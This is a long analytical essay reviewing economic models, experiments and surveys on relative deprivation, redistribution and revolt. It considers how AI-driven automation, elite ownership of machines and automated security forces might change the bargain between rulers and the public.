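In their 2000 model, revolt is more attractive in bad years, because it disrupts production for a time and there is less output to lose. A recession can therefore trigger a revolt in a rich country as well as a poor one. The risk depends on how low income is by that country's usual standard, so the model still has no income level at which people become too comfortable to rebel.

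### When people want rights as well as goods

In these models people want political power only for the income it brings. If they also value political rights for their own sake, their absolute living standard starts to matter. In *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy*, Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues (2025) model people as dividing their time between paid work, which buys goods, and political activism, which wins rights. An elite spends money to resist the activism, and the rights the public gains depend on its effort relative to the elite's. The more people have of goods or rights, the less they value a little more of it.

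A rise in wages then has two opposing effects on activism. People lose more pay for each hour they spend on it, but each unit of goods they give up matters less to them because they already have more. Suppose wages double from 10 to 20 units of goods an hour. If each extra unit is now worth 70% as much to people as before, the pay lost in an hour of activism is worth 14 old units to them, up from 10, so they protest less and work more. If each extra unit is worth only 30% as much, the lost pay is worth 6 old units, so they protest more.

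Debowicz and colleagues argue that poor people are usually in the first position and rich people in the second. Growth would then keep people quiet in poor countries and increase demand for rights in rich ones, so a graph of rights against income would be U-shaped. This doesn't follow from diminishing returns alone. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, doubling consumption halves the value of each extra unit. The two effects then cancel out in the basic model, and wages don't affect activism at any income. The U-shape requires the value of extra goods to fall faster than this once people are rich, which Stevenson's evidence gives little reason to expect. People may also value rights more as they get richer, which the model allows for and which would help produce the U-shape.

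To test the prediction, Debowicz and colleagues used data on about 150 countries, measured every five years from 1960 to 2010. They rated how democratic each country's institutions were using the Polity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They compared each country with itself over time so that lasting differences in culture or history would not distort the result. An extra $1,000 of income a head was associated with a score 0.83 points lower five years later when income was below $40,000 a head in 2017 prices, and 0.10 points higher when it was above that level.

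The turning point is uncertain. Debowicz and colleagues chose $40,000 after trying several values. When they fitted a smooth curve instead, the turn came at about $138,000 to $150,000, which almost no country has reached. When they used a different measure of democracy with their preferred method, they found no clear pattern at $40,000 but did find one at $50,000 and $70,000. The upward slope is also shallow. A country that went from $40,000 to $80,000 would at first gain only about four points on the 100-point democracy scale. Many of the countries above the threshold, such as Norway and Canada, were already near the top of that scale and had little room to rise.

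The researchers also looked for the mechanism itself in the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their political interest and activity since 1981. Across about 100 countries, interest in politics fell with national income in poorer countries and rose with it in richer ones. Attendance at lawful demonstrations followed a similar pattern, starting to rise at around $10,000 to $20,000. This supports the idea that richer publics become more active, but the direction of cause is unclear, because people may also demonstrate more once their country has become freer and protest is safer. More demonstrations also don't necessarily mean that a government is in danger, since people in a rich democracy may demonstrate because they expect the government to listen.

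### If there is no paid work to give up

People in this model give up wages when they spend time on activism. If AI made their labour worthless, they would have no wages to lose. Debowicz and colleagues find that at very low wages people spend all their time on activism, because winning rights also wins them a larger share of the country's common resources, such as oil and land. A public without work, living on AI profits, would seem to fit that case and might have both the time and the motive to be very political.

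But their equations also imply that an elite with more to protect fights harder. Suppose all rights are open to contest, the public devotes all its time to activism, and the country's common resources are worth 25 units for each unit of effort. The elite then puts 4 units into resistance, and the public ends up with 20% of the political influence and 5 units of goods. If AI multiplied the resources a hundredfold, the elite would put in 49 units. The public, still campaigning full time, would get 50 units of goods, ten times as much as before, but its influence would fall to 2%.

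This applies the model to a situation its creators did not consider. The model assumes people only work or campaign, which leaves out time spent on family, hobbies and entertainment. It also leaves out the colleagues, unions and ability to strike that come with a job and make activism more effective. A person without a job has more hours for politics but may achieve less with each of them.

### How AI could shift the bargain

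AI would probably raise the elite's share of income, *θ*, if wages fell and only a few people owned the machines. By itself, this makes revolt more attractive. If a revolt would destroy half the economy, the chance of success needed for people to break even falls from 14% when the elite holds 93% of income to 2% when it holds 99%. People with almost nothing of their own would gain on average even from a revolt that was unlikely to succeed, unless the elite paid them not to revolt.

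AI could raise or lower *μ*, the damage from revolt. An automated economy might survive a change of government well, because the machines would work for whoever controlled them. But data centres and power lines are easy to sabotage, and the owners might be able to lock or erase their systems before losing them. If rebels expected to take over a country whose machines no longer worked, *μ* would be close to 1 and revolt would be pointless however unequal the country was.

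Surveillance and autonomous weapons would make a revolt less likely to succeed, give people fewer opportunities to organise, and make repression cheaper. Existing technology provides some evidence for this. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases quelled it. AI could also help the opposition by exposing official lies or breaking into the government's computers, but only if people had access to capable systems that the elite could not switch off.

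As machines took over work, strikes would lose their force and the government would collect less tax from wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay has made up around 60% of US national income for over a century. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income. If *L* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people avoid the tax or cut back on taxable work, the maximum is

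*L* / (1 + *εL*).

If *ε* is 1, a fall in labour's share from 60% to 7% would lower the maximum revenue from 37.5% of national income to 6.5%. Taxing AI could replace the lost revenue, but it could not restore the government's dependence on its citizens.

Suppose these changes happen together and the public earns nothing. In the bargaining model, the elite would have to pay it a share *s*(1 − *μ*) of total income, assuming the threat of revolt was permanent and the elite's promise therefore believable. If total income has grown from 100 to 2,160, as in the earlier example, and a revolt would destroy half of it, then *μ* is 0.5. With a 10% chance of success, the public would receive 108, a third more than the 80 it earned before AI. With a 1% chance, it would receive about 11. Growth could raise living standards for a while even as the public's bargaining power collapsed, but only as long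 as it outpaced that decline.

How much the elite has to pay therefore depends heavily on whether incomes become concentrated before or after it automates its police and army. If incomes become concentrated first, revolt becomes attractive while it's still possible, and the elite has to pay generously or face serious unrest. If automation comes first, the elite may never need to pay. An elite that foresaw this could make modest payments for a few years while it automated its police and army, and then stop paying.

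### Would anyone keep paying?

Several writers expect those in power to lose interest in the public for this kind of reason. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, takes its title from the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil income, and extends the comparison to companies. It argues that both governments and companies would gain more by investing in AI than in people once AI produced their income. The argument relies on these incentives and doesn't assume that anyone is cruel.

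Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to schemes for sharing the wealth. If people lost their wages and the state supported them from AI profits, the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens as they lost theirs over the state. This would worsen the imbalance of power even if the payments made up for the lost wages.

Carvalho describes three ways in which AI could amplify the political effects of automation. First, the AI industry could merge with the security state and absorb much of the economy. Second, mass unemployment could leave people without the skills or habits to compete with machines. Third, and most relevant to consent, elites could stop needing workers or fearing revolt. European elites accepted the welfare state and wider voting rights partly because unrest threatened their safety and their factories. Without those pressures, he argues, they would have no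 incentive to pay for a basic income. AI-generated virtual worlds might also keep people distracted.

He adds that automation could make the rich harder to tax. A rich family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages and buys food and services, and the government taxes several of these transactions. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its household, there would be few transactions left to tax. The family would also need hardly anyone else, whereas even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith.

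Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely worst case. He thinks one part of it, a collapse in people's productivity, might prevent an AI-driven boom. Without one, there would be no rising consumption to keep people quiet. He also expects industry to be less concentrated if capable AI turns out to be cheap to build and run.

One reply is that abundance makes generosity very cheap. In the hypothetical society, the public's income of 160 is about 7% of the total. If the elite's income rose another tenfold, supporting the public entirely at that level would take less than 1% of it. Even rulers who cared only slightly about other people might pay that voluntarily, as many rich people already do when they give to charity. This is a good reason to doubt that people would starve in an extraordinarily rich country. It's a weaker reason to expect their incomes to keep rising, and it gives them no protection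 if a later ruler cares less. Rulers in an arms race might also want to spend even that 1% on more machines.

Another reply is that voters still control the state in democracies, and people don't have to work to vote. Pensioners show that the vote can be valuable even to people who don't work. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and cites research that attributes the entire fall to higher Social Security benefits. Most of the recipients could not have threatened a strike. Drago and Laine themselves point to Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has shared the proceeds widely.

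Pensioners, however, live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old, and soldiers and officials have so far carried out what voters decide. Acemoglu's lectures also include a model in which a small elite responds to democracy by spending more on lobbying, bribery and other informal power. Under some conditions, the elite then gets its way as often as it would without elections. This extreme result weakens if democratic rules limit what money can buy, but it shows why the right to vote may not be enough when one side can outspend the other twelve to one.

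If voters still control the state, they have most to gain by acting early. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use, which the seller would pay as a percentage of each customer's bill, and want it passed before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. The Gulf monarchies have spent heavily on their citizens, so dependence on oil has not always meant neglect, and Irwin and colleagues are wrong to support their argument by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. An early tax would still face the commitment problem, since a later government could repeal it or spend the money on something else.

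### Sharing computing power as well as money

Some proposals would give people part of the technology as well as part of the income. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a share of the computing capacity that runs an advanced AI model and could use, sell or donate it. Drago and Laine also want to spread AI widely, in forms that people control and that make their work more valuable.

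In the simple revolt condition, ownership and cheques have the same effect while both last. If the public's share of income rose from 7% to 47%, revolt would be worthwhile only with at least a 94% chance of success, whatever the source of the money. Ownership and cheques differ in how easily the elite could take them away. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that redistributing assets can stabilise a democracy if it is hard to reverse, and give land reform and education as examples. Once people own land or have learned a skill, the government doesn't have to renew its promise every year. The danger of a coup is greatest before such a reform is complete, because those who expect to lose their assets may act first. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

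Computing power differs from land because a person's slice would probably sit in a company's data centre, and the company could cut off access as easily as a government could stop a cheque. Carvalho expects AI firms to be able to coerce people and organisations in this way. People who needed money might also sell their slices for years in advance, and the buyers would end up with most of the capacity again. Systems that people run on their own machines would be harder to take away. Carvalho thought DeepSeek's release of a cheap open model in January 2025 had made a future with such systems more likely, though he warned that governments might restrict them for security reasons.

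## Experiments on relative position, handouts and entertainment

In the bargaining models, people calculate what they would gain from a revolt. People also compare themselves with colleagues, resent missing a benefit that a neighbour gets, and spend their evenings watching television. Experiments can show how much these things affect their politics. In a true experiment, researchers choose at random who receives information or money, so any later difference between the groups should come from what they received and not from who was in them. In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control, such as a cutoff score for a benefit or a hill that blocks a television signal, divides people in a similar way. Natural experiments usually involve larger stakes, but it is less certain that the groups were alike to begin with.

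Nearly all of these studies measure attitudes or votes. Only one, on the East German protests of 1989, looks at a real revolt, since researchers could not ethically start a revolt to study it.

### Learning what colleagues earn

In March 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the pay of every California state employee on a searchable website. For the experiment in *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the website, then surveyed everyone at those campuses a few days later. Nearly 50% of the staff who received the email had used the site, compared with about 19% of those who did not receive it. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the new users looked up people in their own department.

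The email did not change anyone's pay, but it made staff who earned less than the median for their department and type of job less satisfied with their job and pay. Their satisfaction fell by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much people normally differ. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Staff who earned more than the median were no happier than before. The email led only about 28% of people to look at the site, so if the whole effect came from them, the share of lower-paid staff in that group who were very likely to look for a new job rose by about 15 percentage points.

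Card and colleagues had considered that lower-paid staff might instead become more satisfied, because they could take a colleague's high salary as good news about what they might earn themselves, much as the drivers in Hirschman's tunnel cheer up when the next lane moves. The comparison is loose, because the website showed an existing gap, not colleagues pulling ahead. The lower-paid staff may also have become more hopeful about getting a better salary but disliked the prospect of bargaining for it.

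People's rank within their department explained their reaction better than how far their pay was from the median in dollars. If the same holds for a whole society, the hundredfold rise in the elite's income in the earlier example might upset people less than its size suggests, because the elite was already at the top and the rise changes nobody's rank. To check that the words "pay inequality" in their email were not causing the effect, Card and colleagues also sent some staff in Los Angeles a similar email about a website listing top administrators' salaries. Among the 503 recipients who answered the survey, those on lower pay were about as satisfied as staff who had received neither email. This weakly suggests that people care less about the pay of those far above them, but many recipients may never have looked at the administrators' salaries.

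Only about one in five employees answered the survey. Two to three years later, Card and colleagues also checked who had left. Employees in the lowest-paid quarter of their department seemed slightly more likely to have left if they had received the email, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive, and a severe recession had made other jobs scarce. Dissatisfied employees can also look for another employer much more easily than dissatisfied citizens can look for another country.

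### Wealth in plain sight

People may react more strongly to great wealth when they can see it. Sands and de Kadt (2020), in *Local exposure to inequality raises support of people of low wealth*, tested this with an experiment in Soweto, a group of poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods in Johannesburg. At randomly chosen times, they parked a BMW near a petitioner who asked passers-by to sign either a petition for higher taxes on the wealthy or one about energy policy. Average household income in the area was about 32,000 rand a year, half the average for Black South Africans.

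The car, a visible sign of wealth, increased support for taxing the rich but made people less willing to take part at all. Reynolds (2020), in *Visible reminders of inequality can raise support for taxing the wealthy*, notes that people were 9% less likely to stop for either petition when it was there. Sands and de Kadt used the energy petition to adjust for this general reluctance. After that adjustment, the car made people 11 percentage points more likely to sign the tax petition, according to UC Merced's *Political Scientists Study Effects of Affluence in Newest Nature Publication* (2020).

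Sands and de Kadt also found that Soweto residents were more likely to favour taxing the wealthy if the area within a kilometre of their home was more unequal. Inequality five or ten kilometres away was not associated with their views. This part of the research was not an experiment, and people in more unequal areas may differ in other ways. Signing a petition is also a mild and legal form of dissent, and nobody knows how long the effect of the car lasted. In South Africa, an expensive car may remind people of racial injustice as well as wealth.

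In *Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization*, Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic (2025) examined how visible wealth affects an actual vote. Their online experiment put 1,440 Americans in groups of 24. Nine people in each group started with about 200 points and fifteen with about 20. Each person could see the scores of only eight others, and the researchers varied whether those eight were mostly rich, mostly poor or a fair sample. Everyone then voted on a tax rate, the median vote won, and the group shared the revenue equally. A 100% tax would have given everyone about 87 points, and the poor could have imposed it because they held 15 of the 24 votes.

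Groups voted for the lowest taxes when the poor saw only other poor people and the rich saw only the rich. The poor in these groups ended up with the fewest points but were fairly satisfied with them. Groups in which everyone saw mostly rich people chose the highest taxes, which left the poor better off but dissatisfied. Tsvetkova describes the people in the segregated groups as "blissfully ignorant" in LSE's *Seeing the rich makes people favour redistribution, but also increases political division* (2025).

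The stakes were points in a game, and chance decided who was rich. People might tolerate a gap more readily if they thought the rich had earned it. Still, the experiment shows that a group's absolute gains and its contentment can move in opposite directions. The heads of AI companies have so far chosen to be conspicuous. An elite that stayed out of sight might face less resentment, even if it gave the public less.

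### Feeling poor in a country full of opportunity

Tocqueville thought people become discontented when they start to imagine a better life. *Economic Development, Mobility, and Political Discontent* (Healy, Kosec and Mo, 2017) tested this idea with an experiment in rural Pakistan. Interviewers visited 2,090 households in 76 villages and divided respondents at random into four groups. They led one group to feel poorer than average and another to think that Pakistan offered great opportunities to move up. A third group received both treatments and a fourth neither.

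Confidence in government fell furthest among people who received both messages. Mo explains in Vanderbilt University's *Progress isn't progress unless it happens for you* that the effect appeared among people with high aspirations, and that feeling poor did much less harm on its own. This fits Tocqueville's account. It also fits Gurr's distinction between disappointment and grievance, because people who believe the country is full of opportunity have more reason to think they are missing something they should have.

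The experiment's results also resemble the later, angry stage of the tunnel effect. They support the hopeful early stage less, because the message about opportunity did not reassure those who felt poor. AI companies' promises of abundance could have a similar effect on people who already feel they are falling behind.

The messages changed how people saw their position without changing what they could buy, so in principle the same discontent could arise among people whose living standards were rising. But the villagers answered questions minutes after hearing a message. Someone whose income had doubled might be harder to persuade that they were poor, and no one in the experiment had lived through the kind of boom Tocqueville described.

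### Cash transfers and those who just miss them

Pakistan's main cash benefit, the Benazir Income Support Programme (BISP), has paid poor women since 2008. At the time of the research, each eligible woman received 3,000 rupees a quarter, about $35, or roughly 9% of what an adult in such families usually spent. From 2011 the government decided who qualified using a wealth score from 0 to 100, with a cutoff of 16.17. A family that scores 16.1 is almost the same as one that scores 16.3, so comparing families just below and just above the cutoff is a natural experiment on the effect of the money.

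Kosec and Mo (2022), in *Does Relative Deprivation Condition the Effects of Social Protection Programs*, combined this with a randomized experiment that made some people feel poorer. They asked about 2,600 villagers which of five brackets their family's monthly income fell into. Half chose from brackets that started at 0–2,000 rupees and ended at more than 10,000, and their answers were spread fairly evenly. The other half saw brackets that started at 0–12,500 rupees and ended at more than 60,000, and 73% of them picked the lowest one. People tend to assume that the middle option is typical, so the higher brackets made the second group feel poor. Researchers call this a prime.

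The interviewers then asked seven questions about the political system, including whether the courts guarantee a fair trial and whether leaders are doing the best job possible. The table gives average support near the cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Without the prime | Primed to feel poor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just qualified for the cash | 37.1 | 38.8 | +1.7 |
| Just missed it | 36.0 | 30.0 | −6.0 |

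Without the prime, the two groups differed by only about one point, even though most recipients had been getting the money for around two years or longer. Recipients spent more, especially on food, saved more and had less debt. The cash had made them better off, but it had not added much to their political support.

Among people who felt poor, the gap was nearly nine points, mostly because support was lower among those who had missed out. Some families above the line received cash under exceptions for disabled members or several young children, which narrows the gap. After adjusting for this, Kosec and Mo estimate that the cash raised support by about 16 points among people who felt poor. They explain that feeling poor changes people's reference point, so they compare their situation with what it would have been if the government had decided the other way about them, and a loss usually hurts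 more than an equal gain pleases.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks in the table. If the prime had made no difference to the effect of the cash, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Among people who received the prime, the cash had a large effect, about 24 points, on those who had not felt badly off before the interview, but there was no sign of an effect on those who had. Kosec and Mo interpret this as a sign that the prime worked on the people it could influence. But if feeling poor makes the cash matter politically, people who already felt poor should have responded too. Few of them were near the cutoff, though, so the estimate for them is very uncertain.

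A natural experiment in Uruguay found a much clearer gain in support for the government. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) studied an emergency cash programme that a new left-wing government started in 2005, comparing households just above and just below the eligibility cutoff. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the effect lasted after the payments ended.

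One reason for the contrast may be that Uruguayans knew whom to credit for the payments, whereas in Pakistan one party founded BISP and others later adopted it and promised to expand it. The surveys also asked different questions, with Uruguay's asking people to compare governments and Pakistan's asking whether they trusted the courts and the political system as a whole. That trust is harder to win, and it would matter more to a ruler worried about revolt. Both studies compared recipients with people who had narrowly missed qualifying, so some of the apparent gratitude in Uruguay may reflect resentment among those who missed out, as Kosec and Mo warn can happen in studies of this kind.

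Transfers can also make people more politically active. Cerkez (2024) examined large-scale help for poor households in rural Pakistan. Four years later, the help had increased their political participation, whatever their political sympathies, but had not changed their views on redistribution. This counts against the idea that households with more money will stay out of politics, though it isn't evidence of unrest, because people can participate by voting for the government.

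### A payment that leaves nobody out

None of these programmes paid everyone, so predictions about a universal payment go beyond the evidence. Kosec and Mo (2023) warn, in *How relative poverty influences responses to social protection programmes*, that aid which excludes many people who feel poor may lower trust in the state. The most obvious advantage of a universal payment is that it would avoid this problem by excluding nobody. But it might also earn less gratitude, because recipients would not see others in their position going without.

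After a few years, people would probably treat the payment as normal and judge the government by whether it kept rising. If people feel losses more strongly than gains, steady payments might earn little support while a cut caused much more anger. A cut would also affect the whole country on the same day, whereas cuts to targeted benefits disappoint smaller groups, which have more trouble finding allies.

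An equal payment also keeps recipients in the same income order, unless it replaces their other income. Suppose a programmer earns 150 and a cleaner earns 30, and both then lose their jobs and receive 160 from AI profits. Both have higher incomes, but the programmer has lost a lead of 120 over the cleaner. Card and colleagues found that people got no extra satisfaction from learning that they earned more than their coworkers, but they might still mind losing that advantage. The cleaner might be pleased both to have more money and to have caught up with the programmer.

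If most people lived on the same amount, comparisons with neighbours might cause less resentment than they do now. People who rarely saw the owners of the machines would resemble the poor players in the segregated groups of Tsvetkova and colleagues' game, who were fairly satisfied. But television and social media would make comparisons with the owners hard to avoid.

Even a universal payment has to exclude some people. A country that taxed its AI companies might pay its citizens but not its migrants, and certainly not the people abroad whose jobs the same companies had automated. Those excluded would be in roughly the same position as the Pakistani families who just missed the cutoff, and some would have their own governments to represent them.

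### Television and the uncensored internet

Carvalho's suggestion that virtual worlds might keep people distracted has precedents in research on older media. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Kern and Hainmueller used a natural experiment in East Germany, where most people could watch West German television but those around Dresden could not, because they lived in a valley far from the transmitters. Using surveys from the last years of communist rule, they found that watching West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life in their country and with its government.

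That is surprising, because western programmes showed people a richer country every night, which the Soweto experiment suggests might make them more discontented. Kern and Hainmueller explain the result by showing that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism more bearable. Applications to leave the country were more common where people could not receive the programmes, which supports this explanation. However, the Dresden region may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways, and East Germans had good reason to be careful about what they told an official survey.

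The government fell in 1989 anyway. Kern later examined that year's protests and found no sign that access to West German television had sped up or slowed their spread. Entertainment may have made people more content in ordinary times, but it did not save the government once Hungary opened its border and crowds began to gather.

In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei studied how entertainment television affected votes in a democracy. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels spread across Italy in the early 1980s and at first showed almost nothing but entertainment. Some towns received them several years before others, partly because of where the transmitters and hills were, which created another natural experiment. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about one percentage point better in the towns that had received his channels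 early, and the advantage lasted for five elections.

One point is small compared with the 21% that his party won nationally, but the early programmes contained hardly any politics. Durante and colleagues found that people who had grown up with the channels scored lower on tests of cognitive skill as adults and were less involved in civic life. They were also more likely to support the Five Star Movement, a newer populist party that opposed Berlusconi. Entertainment seems to have made these voters easier for populists to win over. If an elite relied on entertainment to keep people quiet, a rival could become better at appealing to the same audience.

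Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave randomly selected students free software for getting around China's internet censorship. Nearly half of these students never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. Access to banned news alone had little effect on what the students believed.

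For several months, some students also received encouragement to read the foreign press, including quizzes with small rewards for answers they could find there. Many of them kept reading after the rewards ended. They came to trust the government less and to expect slower economic growth, and more of them planned to leave China. But they passed little of what they learned on to their classmates, so Chen and Yang concluded that censorship could survive even if many people had access to an open internet.

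A few months of mild encouragement overcame the students' early lack of interest, which had looked like satisfaction. They had been quiet partly because they were poorly informed. The students who changed their minds reported only new attitudes and plans, and one of those plans, moving abroad, does not threaten a government. The students were also unusually well educated and had good prospects, so other people might have responded more or less strongly.

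An AI assistant could work like the free software, answering any question honestly but only when asked. It could also work like the quizzes, drawing people's attention to things they had not thought to look for. Whoever controlled the assistant would have considerable influence over which it did, and could have it entertain people instead.

### When acting has a cost

Telling an interviewer that the courts are unfair requires little sacrifice. In *Explaining inequality tolerance in the lab*, Lois and Petkanopoulou (2023) ran a true experiment in which people had to give something up to reduce inequality. They recruited 232 people in Britain to play in groups of four. The researchers told participants that chance would place them in either a low-income group, with £1 a round, or a high-income group, with £5, but put everyone in the low-income group.

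In each of ten rounds, the players received ten points to divide among three uses. They could exchange points for 5p each or spend them competing for a place in the high-income group, although no place was ever available. They could also put points into a common pool, which would transfer income from the rich if it reached either of two targets. Reaching the lower target changed the incomes to £2 and £4, and reaching the higher one gave everyone £3. Both targets were higher for some groups than for others. For example, if four players put in 15 points between them, they would reduce the gap in a group with easier targets but achieve nothing in a group with harder ones.

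All the groups began by putting about half their points into the pool. The share stayed near half in the easy groups but fell to 17% by the last round in the hard groups. Players in the hard groups used some of the points they held back to compete for promotion and exchanged the rest for cash. The gap between rich and poor was the same for everyone at the start of every round, so a fall in inequality doesn't explain why these players put less into the pool.

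Lois and Petkanopoulou also told some players that earlier participants had put the chance of a promotion round at 50%, and told others that they had put it at 10%. The higher figure led players to spend more on trying to move up but did not reduce their contributions to the common pool. Players kept competing even after ten rounds without a promotion. This counts against Hirschman's prediction that frustrated hope turns into anger, though a 25-minute game is a poor test of patience that might take years to run out.

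The players risked only pennies and could not be arrested, but within those limits the experiment supports Tilly and Skocpol's view that people act when they think they can succeed. It also shows that they may be easy to discourage. An AI-equipped state might be able to deter protest without making it impossible, as long as people saw the first few attempts fail.

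## Surveys of income comparison, satisfaction and protest

Unlike most experiments, surveys include people who have marched or gone on strike, so they can show whether people who feel worse off than others are the ones who protest. They are weaker evidence of cause than experiments, because people choose whom to compare themselves with and whether to protest.

### Deprived as a person or as a group

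The term "relative deprivation" comes from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War, directed by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and published in 1949. They include the survey of airmen and military policemen that Hirschman discussed. Stouffer explained the airmen's frustration about promotion more simply than Hirschman did, arguing that soldiers compared themselves with the people around them and that an airman saw many of his peers promoted.

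Pettigrew (2015), in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, describes another of Stouffer's puzzles, that Black soldiers in southern camps were more satisfied than those in northern camps even though the South was strictly segregated. Stouffer reasoned that they compared their lives with those of nearby Black civilians rather than Black soldiers in the North, whom they never saw.

Stouffer hadn't asked the soldiers about these comparisons. He proposed them afterwards to explain his results, and because he left no standard question, later researchers invented hundreds of their own. Pettigrew says relative deprivation requires three steps: people compare themselves with someone, conclude that they are at a disadvantage, and resent it as unfair. A cleaner who knows surgeons earn far more, but thinks they deserve it, has stopped at the second step.

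In 1966 the British sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished between feeling deprived as an individual and as a member of a group. A programmer who thinks she earns less than her colleagues may ask for a raise or look for another job, as some of the University of California staff planned to do. If she thinks programmers as a whole have lost out to the owners of AI, a raise for her alone won't resolve her grievance, and she has reason to join a union or a march. AI could turn many personal grievances into group ones by harming a whole occupation at once.

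### Why the average effects are small

Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, combined the results of 210 studies covering 186,073 people in 30 countries. They had found more than 860 studies but rejected about three-quarters, mostly because their researchers had never asked people directly whether they felt deprived. The remaining studies examined many possible consequences of feeling deprived, including illness, crime, prejudice and protest.

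Each link was measured as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The average was about 0.13, which is weak. If half of a population felt deprived and half protested, that correlation would mean that about 57% of those who felt deprived protested, compared with 43% of everyone else.

Smith and colleagues blamed poor measurement for much of this weakness. Many surveys measured only whether people had less than others, not how they felt about it. In one popular question, people place their life on a ladder between the worst and best lives they can imagine. Their answers show how far they are from the best life, but not whether they feel cheated. Many studies also tried to predict group behaviour from personal grievances. The average correlation rose as the measures improved.

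| Which results | Average correlation | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest measures | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| All results | 0.13 | 1.8% |
| Questions asked about feelings or fairness | 0.17 | 2.7% |
| Grievance and response also at the same level, personal or group | 0.20 | 4.1% |
| Measures also reliable | 0.23 | 5.3% |

The average result for protest and other collective action similarly rose from 0.15 to 0.23 with the best measures. It matters whether a grievance concerns the group or the individual. In one survey of university teachers, those angry that their university paid its staff less than comparable universities did were more willing to protest, while those angry about their own pay reported more stress.

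Even the best measures of relative deprivation explain only about 5% of the differences between people, so it is one influence on protest among many. In 26 studies that measured both, feeling deprived still predicted the outcomes better than actually having a low income, with average correlations of 0.18 and 0.12. A government that tracked only household budgets would therefore miss the stronger of these two weak predictors.

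Resentment does not always turn against those in power. Pettigrew and a colleague found that white Americans who thought their group was losing out were more likely to vote for George Wallace, a segregationist candidate for president. In France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, people with similar feelings were more prejudiced against immigrants, paid less attention to politics and had less faith that they could influence it. People who lost status in an AI boom might likewise blame foreigners or give up on politics instead of opposing the owners of the AI.

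### Feelings that national statistics can't show

Protest researchers largely abandoned relative deprivation in the 1970s and 1980s, for what Pettigrew thinks was a bad reason. Gurr had estimated how deprived people felt from trade, inflation, economic growth and news reports of hardship, rather than by asking them. His critics used the same kind of evidence. Snyder and Tilly compared hardship with collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and found no J-curve. Another study found no link between unemployment and political killings in Northern Ireland from 1922 to 1985.

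Both sides risked the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. If unemployment and protests both double in the same year, the unemployed may be protesting, or they may be staying at home while people with jobs march against the government's handling of the slump. The national figures would be the same in both cases. Pettigrew notes that the better-off members of a disadvantaged group often protest more than the worst-off, partly because they have more contact with people who have more than they do.

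He is right that national figures can't refute a theory about individual feelings, but they can't confirm it either. They do help with what a ruler wants to know, which is when unrest will come, though no theory has predicted that well. Brookings' *Why are people protesting* cites work by Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder, who found that models based on grievances could not reliably predict nonviolent uprisings, and that models based on organisation and political opportunity did no better.

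Pettigrew accepts that relative deprivation alone can't explain protest movements. He favours the sociologist Robin Williams's 1975 account, which combines relative deprivation with the critics' interest in organisation. Williams expected sustained protest when a group feels deprived, especially of prestige and political power, and the loss is sudden. The group must also be large and united and have recently gained economic and political power, and the authorities must seem weak or divided. A rapid transfer of power to AI companies could create the sense of loss but remove several of the other conditions.

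### Anger, belonging and the belief that protest can work

*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) compares three reasons for joining a protest. People may think their group suffers an injustice, identify strongly with the group, or believe it can change things by acting together, which psychologists call group efficacy. Across 182 sets of results, the three reasons had similar correlations with collective action: 0.35 for injustice, 0.38 for identity and 0.34 for efficacy. Each still predicted collective action with the other two held constant.

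People who felt angry or resentful about an injustice were more likely to act than people who only recognised one. The correlation with action was 0.49 when researchers measured feelings about the injustice and 0.31 when they did not. Identifying with a movement, such as feminism, predicted action better than identifying with the group it represents, such as women.

The efficacy result supports the distinction between satisfied people and powerless ones. Neither group protests, but researchers could tell them apart by asking about injustice and efficacy separately. Satisfied people would see little injustice, while powerless people would see a great deal but think protest was useless. This would only work where people could answer honestly.

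Van Zomeren and colleagues also found that injustice and efficacy predicted action better when a group faced a particular event or decision, such as higher tuition fees, than when its disadvantage was a lasting part of society. A gradual loss of influence to AI would be a lasting disadvantage, while mass layoffs at a well-known firm or a cut in a universal payment would give people a particular event or decision to protest against.

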